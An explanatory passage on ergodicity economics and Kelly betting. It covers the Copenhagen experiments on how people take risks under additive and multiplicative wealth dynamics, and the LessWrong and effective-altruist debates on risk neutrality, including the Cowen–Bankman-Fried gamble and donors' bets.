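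Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, described ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification" and argued that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch*. They read Ford and Kay as claiming that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and countered that uncertainty is large wherever the model operates. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, said that the reply misread their paper and left their criticism unanswered.

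Whether uncertainty shrinks over time depends on the quantity measured. At a leverage of 1.54 in the 2011 example, the standard deviation of an investor's average growth rate is 5.1 percentage points over thirty years and 2.8 over a hundred, and it eventually goes to zero. Final wealth, however, becomes less certain, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of about 4.6 after thirty years and 16 after a hundred. Maximizing the growth rate is easy to justify to an investor who cares about the growth rate itself, but one who cares about final wealth still faces a great deal of risk and has to decide how much of it to accept.

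### The Copenhagen experiments

People might in fact maximize growth, whether or not they should. In a 2017 experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, participants repeatedly bet part of their money in a game where the growth-optimal stake was 20% of it. They staked about 15% on average, with wide variation between people and from bet to bet. This fits growth maximization, but it also fits ordinary caution. A better test is to change how gains accumulate and see whether the same person's choices change.

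Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, did this with 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). On one day, abstract images added or subtracted fixed sums of up to 428 kroner. On the other, different images multiplied wealth by factors from about a half to about two. After learning what each image did, participants made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each a coin toss between two images. They did not see the outcomes, and ten of their chosen gambles, picked at random, determined the day's payment.

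The experimenters then estimated the γ that best explained each person's choices. Growth maximization predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average increase was 1.001. All 18 participants' estimates were closer to the growth prediction than to the prediction that γ stays the same. The raw choices fit the growth prediction less well. Linear and logarithmic utility predict different choices in only 25 of the 312 trials. In these trials, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day, though a consistent maximizer of linear utility would hardly ever have taken it on the additive day.

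Doctor and colleagues had criticized an early version of the study on several grounds:

- Participants received only a final payment, but the analysis treated each choice as though its outcome were paid out at once.
- Limits on the payment meant that wealth was never fully additive or multiplicative.
- Compounding is harder to work out than addition, so people might have been more cautious on the multiplicative day because they were less sure what their choices would lead to.

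They added that economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, so one more violation would change little.

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues found that people were more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics only when they had to answer quickly. The Copenhagen experiments also used short time limits, so the evidence for adaptation comes from quick decisions.

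In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and three colleagues, including Peters, repeated the test with a larger sample and a preregistered plan. Participants' wealth stayed on the screen, and they saw the result of every gamble and its effect on their wealth before choosing again. They had 2.2 seconds for each choice. Their real payment was proportional to their final wealth in the game and averaged about $75.

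| | 2021 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per condition | 312 | 160 |
| Outcomes that counted | 10, drawn at random | all |
| Wealth visible while choosing | no | yes |
| Estimated γ, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.27) |
| Estimated γ, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. All 58 participants had a higher estimated γ in the multiplicative condition. This is partly because the method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, but the group's overall shift is large and close to the predicted size. Participants who were more cautious in one condition also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, so Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory needs both dynamics and personal traits. This position is more moderate than Peters and Gell-Mann's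 claim to have no need for utility.

### What adaptation implies for expected utility

The new design deals with the hidden wealth, the ten random payments and the limits on what participants saw while learning. It also reduces the worry about unclear outcomes, since participants learned the images equally well in both conditions. Two of the economists' objections remain, because Skjold and colleagues still controlled wealth during the choices and still modeled each choice separately, applying a utility function to wealth at that moment. They call this "a specific interpretation of expected utility theory", and their results are strong evidence against it.

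Expected utility theory can also apply to final wealth, in which case a person with a fixed utility function may well behave differently in the two conditions. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility of final wealth has 1,000 points and can toss a coin to gain 400 or lose 300. If this is the last round, they should refuse, because the average logarithm of their wealth would fall by 0.010. If they expect another 9,000 points from later additive rounds, they are choosing between a sure 10,000 and an even chance of 10,400 or 9,700, and they should accept. If the coin instead raises wealth by 40% or cuts it by 30%, with more compounding to follow, they should refuse however many rounds remain, because later rounds multiply both results equally. An experimenter who analyzed each choice separately would conclude that this person's γ had changed, although it was 1 throughout.

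The 2026 data do not fit this simple version well. In the additive condition, such a person's measured γ would be roughly their current wealth divided by the final wealth they expect. It would approach 1 towards the end of the session, and it would average at least one half if wealth rose steadily. Skjold and colleagues estimated 0.10 and found the same shift between conditions in the first and second halves of the session.

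A version that includes money outside the laboratory and the limit on winnings is harder to rule out. For someone with ordinary savings, a payment of around $75 is too small to justify much caution, which would explain a γ near 0 in the additive condition. In the multiplicative condition, wealth compounds over 160 rounds. Without controls, random draws of the experiment's images would typically raise or lower it by a factor of about 600, but the payment could not exceed about $730. A player who expects a ceiling gains nothing from wealth above it. With many rounds left, even someone who cares only about the expected payment would then do well to make steady growth likely, and their choices could look logarithmic. Whether this happened depends on what participants expected, and experimenters could test it by varying the ceiling and the number of rounds while keeping the gambles the same.

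## The dispute among effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruists and rationalists have argued about how people should take risks, whereas the Copenhagen experiments concern how people actually take them. The stakes in these arguments range from a gambler's savings to the future of the world. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many compare options by expected value. Rationalists are a community interested in reasoning and decision theory, and their main forum is the website LessWrong.

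### Whether Kelly betting needs logarithmic utility

In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM (2021) argued that people should understand Kelly betting through repeated bets, because volatility slows growth when gains compound. SimonM agreed that a Kelly bettor also maximizes expected logarithmic utility, but argued that few people know their utility function, while most know they want a strategy they can repeat without going broke.

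Abram Demski's *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) answered that nearly every argument for Kelly betting either fails or relies on logarithmic utility somewhere. Take a bet that doubles the stake with probability 51% and otherwise loses it. A player who values every dollar equally should stake everything, and repetition doesn't change this. Because the rounds are independent, expected wealth after two rounds is the starting wealth times each round's expected growth factor, so maximizing it means maximizing each factor. The player will almost certainly go broke in a long game, but the expected value already includes that possibility. Someone who dislikes this strategy over many rounds therefore doesn't value every dollar equally, and has no reason to stake everything on a single round either.

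People often defend Kelly betting by saying that it gives the best typical result. Demski examines this argument with a game of 100 fair coin tosses, in which heads returns three times the stake and tails loses it. The Kelly stake is a quarter of current wealth. The table shows what happens to a starting sum of $100.

| Share staked each round | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth | Chance of finishing above $100 |
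|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $36,000 | $13 million | 96% |
| A half | $100 | $490 billion | 46% |
| Everything | $0 | $4 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 in 10³⁰ |

Staking half beats the Kelly stake only if at least 59 tosses come up heads, which has a probability of about 4%. The winnings in those cases are so large that expected wealth across all outcomes is about 38,000 times higher than with the Kelly stake.

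Demski objects that the median is a poor guide in general, because it ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes are. *Meetup Notes*, an earlier LessWrong discussion of Peters, gives the example of someone who maximizes the median and is therefore indifferent between a sure $100 and a gamble with a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of death. Maximizing a low percentile, such as the second, avoids this mistake but ranks equally all options that carry a 10% chance of the worst outcome. Demski concludes that the Kelly stake appeals to people because they value money roughly logarithmically, so each extra dollar is worth less to them the more they have.

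Demski takes Peters's own argument more seriously, as a decision theory for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in a long series of trials. But Demski objects that Peters chooses what to average ad hoc. Peters averages the growth rate of wealth, and measuring growth by ratios instead of differences amounts to choosing the logarithm. The objection is only partly fair, because if wealth follows geometric Brownian motion, the logarithm is the only increasing function of wealth, apart from a change of scale, whose changes always have the same distribution. Still, this doesn't give a person a reason to maximize that function, or determine which endless series of bets a given decision belongs to. Choosing a career belongs to no obvious series, and no real series is endless, because the player eventually dies.

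Demski once hoped that repetition would at least push cautious people towards Kelly betting. A trader with many bets left before retirement might then act as though utility were logarithmic, whatever the money was for. The economist Jan Mossin had already ruled this out in the 1960s with a result like Merton's, in which the best leverage doesn't depend on the horizon.

Demski thinks one of SimonM's arguments works without logarithmic utility, namely that no rival strategy beats Kelly more than half the time. That matters to people who want to be richer than their neighbors. But in a single round of the 51% bet, a player who stakes everything finishes ahead of a Kelly bettor 51% of the time. SimonM also lists a result that holds exactly, which is that the ratio of the rival's final wealth to the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1. The rival therefore has at most an even chance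 of finishing with at least twice as much. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, whose theorem SimonM cites, show that the rival's chance of finishing ahead is at most one half if players can first swap their starting money for a random amount with the same expected value.

### A 51% chance of doubling the world

The economist Tyler Cowen posed the same odds with a much larger stake in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes, said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

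Bankman-Fried first cautioned that the second Earth must not be a place people would have colonized anyway, and that it is hard to see how anyone could know the odds were as stated. He then accepted the pure hypothetical and did not refuse to keep playing. When Cowen suggested that this would lead to nonexistence, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to play.) After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times the starting value. The chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, in which case there are 1,024 Earths.

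FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The fraud gave effective altruists a strong motive to look for a principled way to refuse the gamble, though it doesn't show that risk neutrality is wrong.

In 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed using expected value for single and additive gambles, and Peters's time averages for repeated multiplicative ones. The contributor simulated 500 worlds in a game where each round had a 90% chance of doubling happiness and a 10% chance of ending it. The last world disappeared in round 59 of a planned 200. Under the proposed rule, longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, could value every life equally and still refuse the game.

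Critics replied that nobody can have both. The contributor had written that no consequentialist would agree to 200 rounds in advance, but a risk-neutral one would, because expected happiness is about 10⁵¹ times the start even though the chance of survival is about 1 in 1.4 billion. The proposed rule can also contradict itself. Two rounds of Peters's coin toss are the same as one gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. The rule rejects this gamble when it is described as two rounds but accepts it when it is described as one, because the expected gain is about 10%.

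The contributor had also argued that extinction is an infinite loss, which would settle the matter without time averages. Another critic pointed out that the loss is finite if happiness stays constant and some risk of extinction remains. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the expected future contains about 1,000 years of happiness at the present level.

A concave utility function, on which each further gain counts for less, is enough to justify refusing the 51% gamble. If utility is the square root of the world's happiness, playing has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for not playing. Very little concavity is needed, since any relative risk aversion γ above about 0.03 leads to the same choice.

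This reply is harder to defend when the odds are better. At 90%, playing is worth 1.27 on the square-root scale, so the same person accepts. They also accept the next 199 rounds, because this utility function gives the same answer at every level of happiness. A person would refuse only if γ were above about 0.85 or their utility function had a ceiling. For example, if present happiness is 1 and the utility of happiness c is c/(1 + c), a person would play the 90% game twice, be indifferent about a third round and refuse a fourth. All these functions imply that saving a life counts for less when the world is already happy, which many utilitarians find unacceptable.

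One critic on the forum added that the growth criterion can't compare additive with multiplicative bets. For example, an additive bet might offer an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, and a multiplicative bet a 99% chance of multiplying one's money by 100 and a 1% chance of losing a ten-thousandth of a percent of it. Peters and Gell-Mann would measure the first in dollars per round and the second as a percentage per round, even though the second is plainly better for anyone with more than a few cents. Peters and Adamou can answer that someone who keeps repeating the multiplicative bet will almost surely overtake someone who keeps repeating the additive one.

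The objection is stronger against bets that mix multiplicative and additive changes, such as an even chance of doubling one's money or losing a dollar. Losing the dollar would hardly matter to someone with $1,000 but would wipe out someone who has only $1. No increasing function of wealth changes in the same way at both levels of wealth, so the mapping from dynamics to utility fails, as it does for the saver with a salary.

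### Stakes that cannot be divided

If players could choose their stake, the leverage result would deal with the 51% gamble easily. The expected gain is 2% and the variance is almost exactly 1, so optimal leverage is 0.02, which matches the Kelly stake of 2%. Wealth would then grow by about 0.02% a round. But Kelly named two requirements for the theory: a gambler must be able to reinvest profits and to vary the amount staked. Nobody can stake 2% of the world in Cowen's game, so the only choices are a leverage of 0 and a leverage of 1. At 1, the growth rate is

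0.51 ln 2 + 0.49 ln 0 = −∞.

The growth parabola would give only about −0.48, because it comes from a model in which prices never jump to zero.

The criterion therefore rejects the gamble, but it would also reject a thousandfold gain that carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. It cannot rank dangerous options, because a policy with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a policy with a 50% risk both have a growth rate of minus infinity. Every real option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction, so the criterion gives no guidance on the decisions longtermists care about most. Logarithmic utility has the same defect if the end of the world counts as zero.

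One possible repair is to give extinction a small positive value, but the result then depends on the value chosen. The 90% gamble fails the criterion if extinction counts as a thousandth of present happiness and passes if it counts as a hundredth, with the dividing line at 1/512. Another repair is to compare chances of survival first and growth only between equally safe options, but then no benefit could justify even the smallest extra risk. Both repairs require a judgment about how bad extinction is, which can't be derived from growth rates.

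The possibility of ruin also undermines the advice for additive bets. *Meetup Notes* discusses a player with $30 who gains $15 on heads and loses $11 on tails. The average gain is $2 per flip, so someone maximizing additive growth accepts the bet. But if the player can't go into debt, there is a one-in-eight chance that the first three flips are all tails and end the game.

The forum contributor was right that repetition deserves attention in practice. The contributor's example was a funder who keeps paying laboratories to create dangerous viruses to help prepare vaccines. If each of fifty such projects had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. A funder who looks at one grant at a time could easily overlook this, but an expected-value calculation for the whole program would include it.

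### Donors and the weekly dollar

Charitable money can be divided, so the leverage result is more useful to donors. The usual argument for bold giving starts from the difference between personal and charitable spending. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* discusses a choice between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. For personal spending, the certain sum is far better because one person soon runs out of useful things to buy. A donor can keep finding people to help, so there is a stronger case for taking the gamble, which has the larger expected value.

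Bankman-Fried considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake was $10,000, but he wrote that he would stake about $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that people who want to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and perhaps also the least successful.

Peters allows an exception that supports part of this view. He cites Kelly's gambler with the weekly dollar, who should maximize expected return, and adds that expected value is a suitable guide whenever the stakes are much smaller than total wealth. For a donor, the relevant wealth may be all the money available to a cause.

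Suppose the good that a cause does grows with the logarithm of its total funding, and one donor holds 1% of that funding. If this donor stakes everything on the 51% bet, only 1% of the total is at risk. That is less than the Kelly stake of 2%, so betting everything is reasonable. A donor who holds 20% of the funding should stake only a tenth of their money. On the same assumption, the 10% chance of $15 billion is better than the certain $1 billion only if other donors supply more than about $11.5 billion.

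Donors' bets must also be largely independent. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a 2023 LessWrong post, illustrates this with two gamblers who each have $100 and a 60% chance of doubling any stake. Alice can buy a hundred separate $1 tickets and will probably end the round with about $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price he likes, and his money grows fastest, by about 2% a round, if he always stakes a fifth of it.

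Suppose fifty donors each hold 2% of a cause's funding, and each stakes everything on the 51% bet. If they toss separate coins, they are in Alice's position. Total funding rises by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of about 14%, and its expected logarithmic growth is about 1%. If they all bet on the same coin, the cause has a 49% chance of losing all its funding. Donors whose fortunes are all in cryptocurrency are close to betting on the same coin.

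An employee who gives away part of each year's salary is much like Kelly's gambler. New money arrives every year, a failed bet loses only the stake, and other donors continue to fund the cause. Bankman-Fried's wealth, by contrast, compounded inside his own companies, and in 2022 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. It withdrew its endorsement of him that November. His losses also fell on FTX's customers, who had not agreed to bear them, so even a good argument for risk neutrality about his own donations would not have justified the risks he took with their money.
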